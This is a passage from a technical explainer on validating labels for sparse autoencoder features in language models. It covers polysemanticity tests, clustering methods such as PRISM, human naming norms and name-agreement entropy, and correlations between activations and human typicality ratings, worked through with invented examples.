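The test also draws its four activating texts from the same strength group, so it cannot detect a meaning that changes from one group to another. To detect such changes, Paulo and Belrose used five texts that all activate the feature, four from one group and one from another. If the meaning did not depend on strength, a judge could only guess the odd text and would be right 20% of the time. They tested Llama 3.1 70B as the judge on 3,700 features. It picked the odd text 51% of the time when four texts came from the strongest group and one from the weakest. When one strong text was placed among four weak ones, it did no better than guessing, and sometimes clearly worse, at about 13%.

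Mixed meanings at low activations would explain both results, because a verse number stands out among four dates but a date does not stand out in a mixed group. But a feature with one meaning could produce the same results if its weak examples were less clear than its strong ones. A score well above 20% is a reason to read the weak examples, and only reading them can show which explanation is right.

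### Labelling each cluster

After finding a second meaning, the researcher can sort the activating texts into groups and label each group separately. *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (Kopf, Feldhus and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that automates this. For each feature, PRISM samples 1,000 excerpts whose average activation is in the top 1%. An embedding model converts each excerpt into a list of numbers that represents its content, and a clustering algorithm sorts the excerpts into five groups. Gemini 1.5 Pro then writes a label for each group from the 20 excerpts with the highest activation.

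Every feature gets five labels, so the similarity of the labels, not their number, indicates whether the feature has one meaning. One GPT-2 XL neuron that OpenAI had listed as possibly monosemantic received labels about quantities and time periods, personal experiences, and indefinite articles. For another feature, nearly all of the five labels mentioned units of time.

Kopf and colleagues scored each label by having Gemini write ten texts that fitted it. The score, AUC, is the probability that the feature is more active on one of these texts than on a random one, so 0.5 means the label is no better than chance. They tested about 60 features in each of four models and compared the results with those for single labels from earlier methods.

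| Features tested | Best of five PRISM labels | Average of the five | Single label, earlier method |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL neurons | 0.85 | 0.65 | 0.64 |
| Llama 3.1 8B neurons | 0.71 | 0.52 | 0.55 |
| GPT-2 Small SAE features | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Gemma 2 SAE features | 0.54 | 0.43 | 0.58 |

PRISM's best-of-five scores for neurons are high partly because it had five attempts and the earlier methods had one. In a control experiment, Kopf and colleagues gave GPT-2 XL neurons labels taken at random from other neurons, and the best of five still scored 0.65, about the same as one genuine label from the earlier method. PRISM's score of 0.85 is still a substantial gain over 0.65, which is the fair baseline. The average PRISM label is hardly better than the earlier method's single label.

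SAE features showed no gain. The scoring method may be part of the reason, because it averages activations over texts of up to 512 tokens. A feature that fires on one date in such a text will have an average close to zero. The AUC formula also gives no credit for ties, and an SAE feature is often exactly zero on both texts, which could explain scores below 0.5.

PRISM would probably need two changes to find the verse numbers in the invented example. First, the researcher should cluster all 180 firing snippets rather than the top 1% of the 10,000 snippets. Only about four of those top 100 contain verse numbers, which is probably too few to form a cluster. Second, the researcher should cluster a few words around each firing token, because clustering whole excerpts may separate dates in sports reports from dates in politics. Paulo and Belrose had a similar problem when they used embeddings to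 measure whether a feature's examples resemble each other. With an off-the-shelf embedding model, their scores had a correlation of 0.42 with human intruder scores. They suspect the model could not interpret the marks on the activating tokens. After they fine-tuned a model for the task, the correlation was 0.78.

### When an "A or B" label is honest

The labels can be combined by joining them with "or". "Dates or Bible verse numbers" describes the invented feature much better than "dates" does, but joining labels this way can make almost any feature look well understood. Suppose the collection also has 60 snippets with room numbers, and the feature fires on two of them.

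| Label | Purity (invented) | Sensitivity (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| Dates | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Dates or verse numbers | 0.92 | 0.66 |
| Dates, verse numbers or room numbers | 0.93 | 0.54 |

Adding an alternative to a label can never lower its purity, so an explainer meant to cover every example will keep adding alternatives. Sensitivity is a better guide to which alternatives belong. The feature fires on 60% of dates and 90% of verse numbers, but on only 3% of room numbers. The label includes room numbers because of two snippets, which may be noise.

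Each part of the label should therefore pass its own test on held-out texts. If the researcher found verse numbers by reading one half of the collection, the feature should also fire on most verse numbers in the other half. The control from Kopf and colleagues is also useful here. A three-part label should score higher than one made of three parts borrowed from other features, since each added part gives a label another chance to match something.

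An accurate label also gives the share of firings for each meaning, for example "dates (67% of firings), Bible verse numbers (25%, weaker)". This label shows that the feature is polysemantic and that about a third of its firings are unrelated to dates. Someone who wants a pure date detector would need to find a different feature or raise the activation threshold.

### How often SAE features have several meanings

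SAEs are supposed to separate meanings, but there are theoretical reasons to expect them to merge some. An SAE has to rebuild the model's activations from only a few active features, and *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs* (Mencattini, Montagna and Locatello, 2026) shows that an SAE can often do this better by combining concepts that occur together.

A small example similar to their model shows why an SAE can merge two concepts into one feature. Suppose the model represents two concepts, A and B, as perpendicular directions of length 1. The SAE has two features, each either on or off, and only one can be on at a time. If each concept has its own feature, the SAE misses one concept whenever both are present, which gives a squared error of 1. Suppose instead that one feature stands for A and B together and the other for A alone. The SAE then makes no error when both are present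 or when only A is, and an error of 1 when only B is. Merging therefore gives a lower average error whenever B occurs with A more often than without it.

Mencattini and colleagues prove for simplified SAEs that if the best SAE at a given sparsity is polysemantic, any monosemantic SAE that reconstructs as well must use more active features. Which concepts merge depends on the training text. For instance, dates often appear at the start of news reports, so a feature labelled "dates" might partly represent the start of a report. A researcher can check this by testing the feature on dates in the middle of a text and on reports that don't open with a date.

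It is much harder to say how many features have more than one meaning. Mencattini and colleagues worked out how a true measure of polysemanticity would have to behave and tested the common measures against this on SAEs for Gemma and GPT-2. None of them clearly passed, and scores based on labels written by language models did worse than far simpler measures. Other researchers' figures are therefore best used to compare SAEs or groups of features.

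Fereidouni and colleagues found less overlap between concepts in SAEs than in the underlying model. For each of four parts of speech, they listed the 80 units with the highest average activation in Gemma 2 2B, then measured how many units all four lists shared. The overlap was about 38% for the model's own neurons, 18% for an SAE with 16,000 features, and lower still for one with 65,000. These figures don't measure the share of features with several meanings, because choosing the highest averages tends to pick features that are active on almost everything, and a feature for the first word of a sentence would fire on several parts of speech and still have one meaning.

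*Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) is the largest study, covering more than 600 SAEs and 28,000 features. A judge model received a feature's label and three texts, one each with low, medium and high activation, and had to rank the texts by activation. Random guessing would get the order right one time in six. Zhang and Wang also ranked the features by dominance, the average share of the total activation that a feature contributes. The judge ordered the texts correctly 61.8% of the time for the most dominant quarter of features and 64.1% for the rest.

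The gap is small, but 65% of the SAEs showed it, and it persisted when Zhang and Wang changed the explainer and the judge or compared features that fire equally often. Two of the seven SAE designs, Gated and JumpReLU, showed no significant gap. The judge can also fail because the label is poor, so its failures don't measure polysemanticity directly. In SAEs trained on synthetic data, where the true concepts are known and no judge is needed, dominant features were again more likely to fire outside a single concept. The features that contribute most to a model's activations are therefore somewhat less likely than average to have one meaning, and they are the most likely to appear in an explanation of what the model did.

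### Two meanings or one shared property

Some features that seem to have two meanings have one that the observer has not recognised. The GPT-2 feature described at the start may be an example. If it responds to both January dates and janitors, those meanings look unrelated until someone notices that both words begin with "Jan". A comment on the Alignment Forum post *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* gives a similar example using entropy, a measure of disorder in physics. Someone who had never heard of entropy might see a neuron become more active both when a system warms up and when two gases mix, and wrongly conclude that the neuron must be polysemantic.

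Dates and verse numbers could also share a property. A date locates a day in the calendar, and a verse number locates a passage in a book, so the feature might represent "numbers that locate something". People can find something in common between almost any two things, so a plausible label is worth accepting only if it predicts new cases correctly. If this one is right, the feature should also fire on page numbers, street addresses, map coordinates and section numbers in laws, but not on prices, weights or scores.

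Texts that use the same digits in different contexts are especially useful tests. "3:16" can be a verse, a time of day, the score of a match or the ratio of two ingredients. If the feature fires on the verse and the time but not on the score or the ratio, that supports the shared property. If it fires on all four, it probably responds to two numbers with a colon between them. If it fires only on the verse, the "A or B" label looks better.

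Suppose that 300 of the 1,750 other numerals in the invented collection locate something, including the room numbers, and that the feature fires on four of them. The label "numbers that locate something" then has a purity of 169/180, or 0.94, but a sensitivity of only 169/550, or 0.31. "Dates or verse numbers" has almost the same purity and more than twice the sensitivity, so the researcher should prefer it. Somebody may later propose a better shared property, but it would have to pass the same test.

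Whether a feature has one meaning also depends on how finely one divides concepts. "Pets" is one meaning to most people, but someone who studies dogs and cats separately could call it two. Zhang and Wang therefore define monosemanticity relative to a set of concepts at a stated level of detail. A practical rule is to accept a single meaning if a short description that isn't a list covers the inputs that activate the feature and excludes similar inputs that don't.

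*Feature Integration Spaces* (Claflin, 2026) suggests that a neuron responding to both "late" and "party" may represent how the two ideas combine, as in "fashionably late". To test this, a researcher can compare the neuron's responses to texts with both ideas, each one alone, and neither. If the neuron fires on either idea alone, a label like "late or party" fits. If it fires only when both are present, the label should describe the combination.

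## Asking people to name the feature

An explainer's label is one reader's answer after one look at the examples. If thirty people name the same feature, their answers may be similar or vary widely, and how much they agree shows how strongly the examples suggest any single name. Psychologists have collected such answers for decades and publish them as concept norms, which are data on how groups of people name, list or describe the members and properties of a concept.

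### How psychologists collect norms

In a category production task, people see the name of a category and write down members of it. Researchers publish counts of the answers as category norms, which Banks and Connell trace back to the United States in 1957. For the best-known set, produced in 1969, Battig and Montague gave 442 students 30 seconds for each of 56 categories, such as birds or units of time, and counted how many students wrote each answer. Later researchers extended the list to 70 categories, and *Category norms with a cross-sectional sample of adults in the United States* reports answers for all 70 from 246 young, middle-aged and older adults.

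Researchers keep repeating the exercise because the answers depend on who gives them. In *Canadian Category Norms*, Kantner and Lindsay (2014) gave all 56 of the original categories to psychology students at the University of Victoria. They note that Canadian and American students give similar answers for clothing but different ones for elective offices, kinds of money and units of distance. People from different countries also interpret dates differently, since Americans read "3/4" as March 4 and British readers read it as 3 April.

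In property listing, people name the characteristics of a thing instead of the members of a category. McRae and colleagues published the standard English set in 2005, covering 541 living and non-living things, with 30 people listing properties for each. They gave the same wording to answers that meant the same thing, removed qualifiers such as "usually", and split compound answers, so that "has four wheels" also counted as "has wheels". They then kept only the properties that at least five of the 30 people had listed. Such lists have known gaps, because people tend to mention what distinguishes a thing from similar things, and they leave out what is hard to put into words, such as the way a particular animal moves.

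Picture naming works in the opposite direction, from the item to the word. Snodgrass and Vanderwart (1980) had 42 people name each of 260 line drawings and published two measures of name agreement that psychologists still use. Naming a feature is closest to this task, but the rater sees a set of texts instead of one drawing and has to work out what they have in common before naming it.

### A procedure for features

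Adapted to features, the method might run as follows:

1. Split the texts on which the feature fires into two halves, and put one half aside.
2. Recruit about 30 raters who have not seen the explainer's label and who resemble the people who will eventually read it.
3. Show each rater 12 texts from the first half, two from each of six activation bands, with the firing tokens marked. Add a few similar texts on which the feature is silent. Draw a fresh set for each rater.
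4. Ask for a short name in the rater's own words, and then ask which of the 12 texts the name does not fit.
5. Have somebody who has not seen the explainer's label merge answers that mean the same thing, following rules written in advance.
6. Give the most common name, without any examples, to a second group of raters. They decide which texts it fits in a new collection that includes the half put aside, and the researcher compares their decisions with the feature's activations.

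Raters should not see the label before they name the feature, because reading a word changes which examples come to mind. Rissman and Lupyan (2024), in *Words do not just label concepts*, asked English speakers to list members of a category after reading its name ("animals"), a few of its members ("dog, cat, mouse") or a definition. Those who read the name listed more typical members. A rater who has read "dates" will probably look for typical dates among the 12 texts and pay less attention to the rest.

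The texts where the feature's value is zero give raters a contrast. *Neural and behavioral signatures of the multidimensionality of manipulable object processing* describes a similar method for tools and other objects that people handle. Participants saw the ten objects at each end of a dimension and wrote up to five labels for the difference between the two groups. A feature in a sparse autoencoder has no opposite end, so the natural contrast is near misses, which are similar texts where the feature's value is zero. If these include prices and sports scores, a rater is less likely to choose the overly broad label "numbers".

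Raters tend to name only what most of their texts share, so it helps to also ask which texts the name does not fit. In the invented example, a rater's 12 texts contain on average eight dates, three Bible verse numbers and one other numeral, and only about 1% of raters see no verse number. A rater may well notice the verse numbers and still write "dates", because no short name covers everything. If the rater then crosses out four of the 12 texts, the answer also gives an estimate of purity, 8/12 or 0.67. This equals the purity in the full collection in this example because the six bands are the same size.

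### Measuring how far people agree

The simpler measure of name agreement is the modal share, which is the percentage of raters who gave the most common name. The other, $H$, takes all the answers into account:

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

Here $p_i$ is the share of raters who gave name $i$. $H$ is 0 if everyone gives the same name, 1 bit if raters split evenly between two names, and 2 bits if they split evenly among four.

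Suppose that 30 raters name the invented feature and that their answers, after merging, are these:

| Name | Raters (invented) | Share $p$ | $-p \log_2 p$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dates | 18 | 0.60 | 0.44 |
| Numbers | 6 | 0.20 | 0.46 |
| Verse numbers | 4 | 0.13 | 0.39 |
| Years | 2 | 0.07 | 0.26 |
| Total | 30 | 1 | 1.55 |

The modal share is 60% and $H$ is about 1.55 bits. With only 30 raters, the 95% interval for the modal share is about 42% to 75%, so a ten-point difference between two features would be weak evidence that they really differ.

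$H$ adds information because a modal share of 60% can arise in several ways. If the other 12 raters had all written "verse numbers", $H$ would be 0.97, which would suggest a second meaning that the researcher should investigate. If they had written 12 different answers, $H$ would be 2.40, which would suggest that many raters were guessing.

Both measures depend heavily on how answers are merged. Suppose the 18 answers under "dates" were originally 11 "dates", five "calendar dates" and two "the date". Without merging, the modal share would be 37% and $H$ would be 2.33. Merging "years" into "dates" as well would raise the modal share to 67% and lower $H$ to 1.24, but that would be merging too freely, because the rule adopted for this label doesn't count a bare year as a date. Whoever merges the answers needs that rule, and a published result should include the raw answers so that others can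 merge them differently.

Cut-offs for rare answers need even more care. McRae and colleagues' threshold of five people in 30 would delete "verse numbers", the only answer that points to the feature's second meaning. In *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts*, Marti, Wu and colleagues (2023) used a more lenient rule for adjectives describing animals and politicians. They had eight people list adjectives for each group, combined synonyms, and kept every adjective that came up more than once. That rule would keep all four names here. A cut-off makes sense for norms, which describe what most people think of. In feature validation, a rare answer may come from the one rater who looked closely, so it is better to test it as a hypothesis.

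Some raters will write "no idea". Snodgrass and Vanderwart left these answers out of $H$ but counted them in the modal share's denominator. If three more raters wrote "no idea" for the invented feature, $H$ would stay at 1.55 and the modal share would fall to 18/33, or 55%.

A poor choice of texts can easily produce high agreement. If all 12 texts came from the invented feature's three strongest bands, which contain only dates, the modal share would approach 100% and $H$ would approach 0. A name agreement figure therefore means little unless the researcher also reports how they chose the texts.

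### Naming dimensions learned from similarity judgements

Psychologists have already asked people to name unlabeled quantities that a computer extracted from data. *How the mind sees the world* (Riesenhuber, 2020) describes the best-known case, a 2020 study by Hebart and colleagues. About 5,000 people saw three pictures of objects at a time and picked the odd one out. The pictures included 1,854 kinds of object, and the 1.46 million answers covered only 0.14% of the possible triplets. Hebart and colleagues trained a small network to predict the choices from a list of weights for each object. The weights could not be negative, and a penalty kept most of them small, much as in a sparse autoencoder. The network started with 90 dimensions, of which 49 remained.

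People named most of the 49 dimensions easily and consistently, with labels such as "food-related" and "red". In another test, participants rated objects along each dimension, and these ratings predicted how similar people would judge pairs of the objects to be. This is good evidence that people can understand dimensions nobody designed by hand. But the dimensions came from human judgements, so they are probably much easier to name than the average feature of a language model.

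Bockes, Hebart and Lingnau (2025), in *Revealing Key Dimensions Underlying the Recognition of Dynamic Human Actions*, used the same approach on 768 one-second videos of human actions and found 28 dimensions. Their naming task is a useful model because it did not rely on the top examples. Each of 21 participants saw up to 21 videos per dimension, spread over seven levels from very typical to not typical at all. The instructions were to consider the whole scale and give up to three labels. The labels included "food", "sport" and "craft".

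The same 21 people then placed 20 randomly chosen videos on each of the 28 scales. Bockes and colleagues calculated how similar each pair of videos was, once from these placements and once from the model's weights. The two sets of similarities had a correlation of 0.78 (95% interval 0.71 to 0.83).

Neither this test nor the earlier one on objects shows that the names are right. In both, example pictures or videos defined the scale, so a participant could place a new item correctly by matching it to the examples and ignoring the name. The correlation also pools all 28 dimensions, so it would hardly change if people misunderstood a few of them. In the procedure for features, the second group should therefore see only the name, and the researcher should score each feature separately.

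To choose the final names, Bockes and colleagues gave ChatGPT each dimension's list of answers and asked for a label that summed them up, taking frequency into account. The resulting label can be a phrase that nobody wrote. For the invented feature, a model might turn "dates", "numbers", "verse numbers" and "years" into "numerical references", which none of the 30 raters proposed and which would also cover prices and scores. Such a phrase may be a good label, but the name agreement figures do not apply to it.

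Other researchers have extended the method to dimensions from artificial networks. Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues (2024), in *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans*, found 70 dimensions in an image classifier and had 12 people label them. Many looked easy to name, but two raters judged them less interpretable overall than 68 dimensions derived from human choices. Direct comparison with the human dimensions also showed that the network's dimensions only approximated the properties they seemed to represent. Du, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models*, gave names such as "animal-related" to 66 dimensions from each of two models, ChatGPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro Vision. They acknowledge that every dimension has several attributes and that they offer only one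 interpretation of each, so the names are better read as general descriptions than as claims that each dimension represents a single property.

### Naming and locating features in vision models

The closest precedent for validating feature labels comes from vision. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, trained sparse autoencoders on six image models and asked people about the resulting features. Two models were trained on labelled photographs, and four were foundation models with broader training. For each feature, participants saw nine images that strongly activated it, heatmaps of where it fired in those images, and a synthetic image made to activate it as much as possible. In one task, they wrote a short description of the feature and rated their confidence in it. In the other, they clicked where they expected the feature to fire in a new image.

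Colin and colleagues designed these tasks to avoid a flaw in an older one. In the older task, people see some images that activate a unit strongly and others that activate it weakly, then choose which of two new images activates it strongly. The researchers repeated that task but replaced the strongly activating images with ones from the middle of the range, which carry almost no information about the unit. People should have scored 50%, but they scored 53% on one model and 60% on another because they could often rule out an answer by working out what the unit did not respond to. Free naming avoids this problem because it gives people no answers to choose between. After subtracting these baselines, the model that had looked less interpretable scored higher, with 27 points against 23 for the other.

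The final analysis used 13,400 responses from 377 people who passed the practice trials and attention checks. The scores below are medians, except for confidence, which is an average.

| Model | Training | Locating (0–100) | Naming | Confidence (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | Labelled images | 80.3 | 0.274 | 3.43 |
| ViT-B | Labelled images | 86 | 0.273 | 3.61 |
| DINOv2 | Foundation | 71 | 0.259 | 3.68 |
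| DINOv3 | Foundation | 80 | 0.260 | 3.41 |
| CLIP | Foundation | 79.7 | 0.266 | 3.51 |
| SigLIP | Foundation | 71.4 | 0.253 | 3.38 |

The models trained on labelled images did best on both tasks, although ViT-S was only slightly better than DINOv3 and CLIP at locating. People were most confident in their descriptions of DINOv2's features, even though DINOv2 came last in locating and second to last in naming. Raters' confidence in a name is therefore not a good reason to accept it.

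The naming score uses CLIP, a model that places images and text in a common space. It is the average similarity between the description and small crops from the nine images that activate the feature most, each taken around the point of strongest activation. Descriptions score between 0.13 and 0.35 with their own feature's images, and about 0.19 with a different feature's images. Because the crops come from the feature's strongest images, the score can miss what activates the feature more weakly, as can a label written from top examples. CLIP is also one of the six models under test, so the score might favour CLIP's features. Colin and colleagues call the score imperfect and say they had no direct way to test free-form descriptions against the features. Such a test is easier with a language model, because a second group of people can apply the name to new texts and the researcher can look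 up the feature's activations on them.

The locating score does use a new image. Let $p$ be the share of the image with less heat than the clicked point, and $p_\mu$ the share with less heat than the image's average. The score is then

$$s = \begin{cases} 0.5\,\dfrac{p}{p_\mu} & \text{if } p < p_\mu \\[2ex] 0.5 + 0.5\,\dfrac{p - p_\mu}{1 - p_\mu} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

and the table multiplies it by 100. Colin and colleagues state that random clicking scores 0.5 on average for any feature. By their formula, however, the average for clicks spread evenly over the image is $0.75 - 0.5\,p_\mu$, which equals 0.5 only when half the image is cooler than average. For a feature that fires in one small spot, 70% of the image might be cooler than average, and random clicking would then score 0.40. The error works against features that fire in a small area, so it cannot explain why models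 with more of them did better. Across the six models, the more concentrated the activations were, the higher the scores for both locating (a rank correlation of 0.91) and naming (0.99).

The pattern comes from only six models and may not hold for text. Still, a feature that fires on one token, such as the "14" in "14 March", is plausibly easier to name than one that is weakly active throughout a paragraph. A locating task for text is also simple to set up. Raters see the examples, read a new passage and mark the token where they expect the feature to fire.

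Colin and colleagues wanted a score for each model, and their pilot showed that testing more features improved the estimate of that score faster than testing the same features more often. Validating one label requires many answers about one feature, so anyone borrowing this design for that purpose should concentrate the raters on fewer features.

### When people agree on the wrong name

Thirty people can share a mistaken first impression. Suppose every text shown for the GPT-2 feature that may respond to the letters "Jan" contained a January date. Nearly all the raters would label the feature "dates in January", because they would have the same incomplete evidence and the same reading habits.

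A name can also make a mixed set of examples look more uniform than it is. *Nameability affects subjective and objective measures of visual similarity* reports that people were more likely to group two shapes together if the shapes shared a name, even though earlier measurements of visual similarity had placed the shapes at equal distances from each other. Similarly, once a rater reading texts has thought of "dates", "John 3:16" may start to look like an odd way of writing a date.

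Adding more raters of the same kind would not fix either problem. The second group can, if its texts include some that fit one name but not a rival, such as sentences about janitors for the "Jan" feature. If the raters say that "dates in January" does not fit such a sentence and the feature fires on it anyway, the name is wrong, however many people proposed it.

### One word, several concepts

People may also agree on a word but mean different things by it. Marti and colleagues asked 1,799 people questions such as whether a finch is more like a whale or a penguin. Each person answered the same 36 questions about one animal or one American politician twice. Their two answers matched 88% of the time, so most people were not guessing. The researchers then grouped people with similar answers, using a statistical method that allows for this much inconsistency and prefers fewer groups.

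The method found 5 to 13 versions of each animal concept and 9 to 19 of each politician. The chance that two randomly chosen people had the same version of a concept was 14% to 70% for the animals and 13% to 33% for the politicians. A second experiment, in which 1,000 people answered yes or no to questions such as "Is a finch smart?", gave similar numbers. Most people agreed that seals are slippery, but they disagreed on whether seals are graceful.

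These figures probably overstate the problem for feature labels. A label mainly needs people to pick out the same things, and two people who disagree about whether a finch resembles a penguin can still point to the same birds when asked to find the finches. The more worrying finding is that people did not notice their differences. Participants tended to guess that about two thirds of others would answer as they did, even when almost nobody did. A researcher who publishes the label "dates" is likely to overestimate how many readers understand it the same way.

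The second group of raters can measure how much this matters. Suppose they read the 90 firing snippets that the researcher set aside and 182 of the 1,820 silent snippets that contain a numeral. These numbers and the ones below are again invented. If the raters follow the written rule, they accept 60 of the firing snippets as dates and eight of the silent ones. Each firing snippet has a weight of two and each silent one a weight of ten, so purity is again 0.67 and sensitivity is 120/(120 + 80), or 0.60.

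Suppose another group gets only the word "dates" and also accepts bare years such as "1998", which appear in 20 of the silent snippets and none of the firing ones. Purity stays at 0.67, but sensitivity for the same feature falls to 120/(120 + 280), or 0.30. Half of the apparent sensitivity depended on a rule that the word "dates" alone does not convey. If the two groups' results differ this much, the published label should include the rule.

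### Features with no everyday name

Some features will get low name agreement even though they respond to something consistent. For example, English has no common word for "numbers that locate something", which was once proposed as the property that dates and verse numbers share. If a feature responded to exactly that property, raters might write "dates", "references", "addresses" and "numbers", and $H$ would be high. $H$ would also be high if the feature responded to a mix of unrelated things, so we can't use low agreement to distinguish the two cases.

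The locating task can help here because it does not require a name. Colin and colleagues point out that a feature may fire in a predictable place and still be hard to describe. Naming and locating scores were correlated across their six models (0.84), but individual features may not follow that pattern. If raters who have seen only the examples can mark the right tokens in new texts, including page numbers and map coordinates, they have understood something they could not put into a short phrase. The researcher can then write a longer definition, or invent a term and define it by a rule and a set of examples, and give that to the second group instead of the most popular name. If the raters cannot mark the right tokens either, the researcher should go back to the examples before trying another name.

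## Comparing activations with typicality ratings

A researcher can use a feature's agreed name to predict which texts should activate it, but not how strongly. People consider some things better examples of a category than others. Psychologists call this typicality and have collected ratings of it since the 1970s. If a feature labelled "dates" represents roughly what people mean by the word, it might activate more strongly on the expressions they consider the best examples of dates. A researcher can collect similar ratings for a feature's label and compare them with the activations.

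### Good and poor examples of a category

A category has graded structure if some of its members are better examples of it than others. Rosch (1975), in *Cognitive Representations of Semantic Categories*, tested whether everyday categories such as fruit, birds and furniture are like this, or whether everything that meets a category's definition belongs to it equally, as an older view held. In the study, 209 students rated 50 to 60 members of each of ten categories on a scale from 1 (a very good example) to 7 (a very poor one). The instructions explained that a retriever is a more "doggy" dog than a Pekinese, regardless of which you would rather own. People can make such judgements reliably. They also categorise atypical members more slowly and less accurately, according to Shea (2024), in *Concepts*.

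Rosch and Mervis (1975), in *Family Resemblances*, looked for the source of the grading. They had 400 students list the attributes of 120 things, 20 from each of six categories. Each attribute $a$ received a weight $n_a$, the number of the category's 20 members that have it. The family resemblance of a member $x$ is the sum of the weights of its attributes $A(x)$:

$$R(x) = \sum_{a \in A(x)} n_a$$

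People rated category members with high family resemblance as more typical. The rank correlation ranged from 0.84 for vegetables to 0.94 for weapons. In a separate experiment, less typical members tended to have stronger ties to other categories.

Four of the categories had only one attribute that applied to all 20 members, and two had none. The most typical members had much more in common. For example, the five most typical vehicles shared 36 attributes, while the five least typical shared two. Rosch and Mervis think people feel certain that a category has a defining property, even when they can't name one, because they are thinking of its most typical members. An explainer that is given only a feature's strongest activations could make the same mistake.

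There is a simple reason to expect a feature to follow typicality. A sparse autoencoder computes a feature from a weighted sum of the model's activations, and sets it to zero if the sum is too low. Suppose that the activations on a word contain a separate direction for each attribute the model associates with it. Then, roughly,

$$f(x) = \max\Big(0,\ \sum_{a \in A(x)} w_a - t\Big)$$

where $w_a$ is the feature's weight for attribute $a$ and $t$ is a threshold. If the attributes that more members share have larger weights, this formula ranks the members in much the same order as family resemblance does. The feature should then fire more strongly on better examples. Real features need not have such weights, so this is a prediction to test and not something to assume.

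### Why a sound label can fail the test

The prediction fails if the feature is a yes-or-no detector. Suppose the model represents "this is a date" as one direction, with the same length for every date. The activation will then be about the same for typical and odd dates, and the small differences will depend on things like the surrounding words. The correlation with typicality would be close to zero even if the feature fired on every date and nothing else.

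Activations could even be lower for more typical members of a category. A large dictionary may contain a separate feature for one common member, and the general feature can then stop firing on that member, a problem called feature absorption. A feature for birds might fire on herons and penguins but not on robins. If the members with their own features are mostly the typical ones, which seems likely, the correlation between activation and typicality will be negative. The label "birds" would still be nearly correct, but it would need an exception for robins.

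A high correlation is therefore some evidence for a label, while a low one is weak evidence against it. A low correlation is still worth investigating because the activation strength may depend on something the label leaves out.

### Running the comparison

The procedure might look like this for "dates":

1. Choose about 40 expressions that range from obvious dates to borderline cases such as "last Tuesday", and add some non-members such as "John 3:16". Do this without looking at activations.
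2. Put every expression into the same set of sentences, run the model, and record the feature's highest activation on the expression or on the token right after it. Average over the sentences.
3. Have about 30 people rate how good an example of a date each expression is, in random order.
4. Ask a different group whether each expression is a date at all, yes or no.
5. Among the expressions that could count as dates, calculate the rank correlation between typicality and activation. Test separately whether the feature distinguishes dates from non-members.

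Rosch's sampling method is a good model for the first step. Rosch took every member that at least ten people had produced in earlier category norms, then added rarer answers at random. Without the rarer answers, the list would contain mostly typical members, leaving little variation in typicality to correlate with activations.

The second step calls for several sentences because a single context can give a misleading result. *How Well Do Deep Learning Models Capture Human Concepts?* (Vemuri, Shah and Varma, 2024) reports a similar problem with pictures of birds. When each kind of bird was represented by one randomly chosen picture, the correlation between an image model and human typicality ratings ranged from −0.25 to 0.47 over 100 trials, with an average of 0.09. Averaging over all the pictures of each bird gave a correlation of 0.24. Text features are also sensitive to context. *Beyond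 a Bag of Features* (Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak, 2026) reports that putting one to five adjectives in front of a noun, as in "yellow shovel", typically switched off between 20% and 60% of the features that had been active on the noun alone.

Typicality ratings already exist for some labels. *Category production norms for 117 concrete and abstract categories* (Banks and Connell, 2022) includes typicality ratings, and 50 of its categories are abstract. A researcher who collects new ratings should ask separately whether each item belongs to the category, because Rosch's instructions tell people to give a 7 both to very poor examples and to things that aren't members, and the rating alone doesn't show which the rater meant.

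The usual statistic is Spearman's $\rho$. Rank the $n$ expressions by typicality and again by activation, and let $d_i$ be the difference between the two ranks of expression $i$. If there are no ties,

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

Spearman's rank correlation is 1 if the two orders are the same, −1 if they are opposite, and about 0 if they are unrelated. Expressions often tie on a sparse autoencoder feature, since many may have an activation of exactly zero. The researcher should give tied expressions their average rank and calculate an ordinary correlation between the two sets of ranks. Rosch's scale gives the best examples a 1, so a feature that activates more strongly on better examples will have a negative correlation unless the researcher reverses the ratings.

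Word frequency and length can both produce a correlation that has nothing to do with the concept. Common expressions may seem more typical and also activate the feature more strongly. A long expression such as "March 14, 2021" has more tokens than "14 March", so its highest activation is the maximum of more numbers. A partial correlation removes the part that a third variable $z$ can account for:

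$$\rho_{ta \cdot z} = \frac{\rho_{ta} - \rho_{tz}\,\rho_{az}}{\sqrt{(1-\rho_{tz}^2)(1-\rho_{az}^2)}}$$

Suppose that, across 40 date expressions, typicality correlates at 0.60 with activation and 0.50 with frequency, and activation correlates at 0.70 with frequency. Controlling for frequency lowers the correlation between typicality and activation from 0.60 to 0.40. The researcher should publish both figures, because the control may remove too much. People may regard some dates as typical precisely because they see them often.

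Finally, ratings from a small group contain noise, which pulls $\rho$ towards zero. To estimate how much, split the raters into two random halves and correlate the halves' average ratings. If that correlation is $r$, the reliability of the whole group's average is about $2r/(1+r)$. The corrected correlation is then

$$\rho_{\text{corrected}} = \frac{\rho}{\sqrt{r_t\, r_a}}$$

where $r_t$ is the reliability of the ratings and $r_a$ is the reliability of the activations, which the researcher can estimate in the same way by splitting the sentences into halves. The correction is approximate for ranks and can give values above 1 in small samples, so the uncorrected figure belongs next to it.

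### Six date expressions

Suppose six of the expressions come out as follows. All the ranks and activations are invented.

| Expression | Typicality rank (invented) | Activation (invented) | Activation rank (invented) | $d^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 14, 2021 | 1 | 8.4 | 2 | 1 |
| 14 March | 2 | 9.1 | 1 | 1 |
| 14/03/2021 | 3 | 7.0 | 3 | 0 |
| February 2011 | 4 | 2.6 | 5 | 1 |
| last Tuesday | 5 | 0 | 6 | 1 |
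| 03/21 (on a bank card) | 6 | 3.2 | 4 | 4 |

The squared differences add up to 8, so $\rho = 1 - 48/210 = 0.77$. If the two halves of the raters correlated at 0.80 and the activations were perfectly reliable, correcting for unreliability would raise $\rho$ to 0.82. Six expressions are enough to show the arithmetic but too few to support a conclusion. Of the 720 possible orders, 37 give a $\rho$ of at least 0.77, so a random order would do so about 5% of the time.

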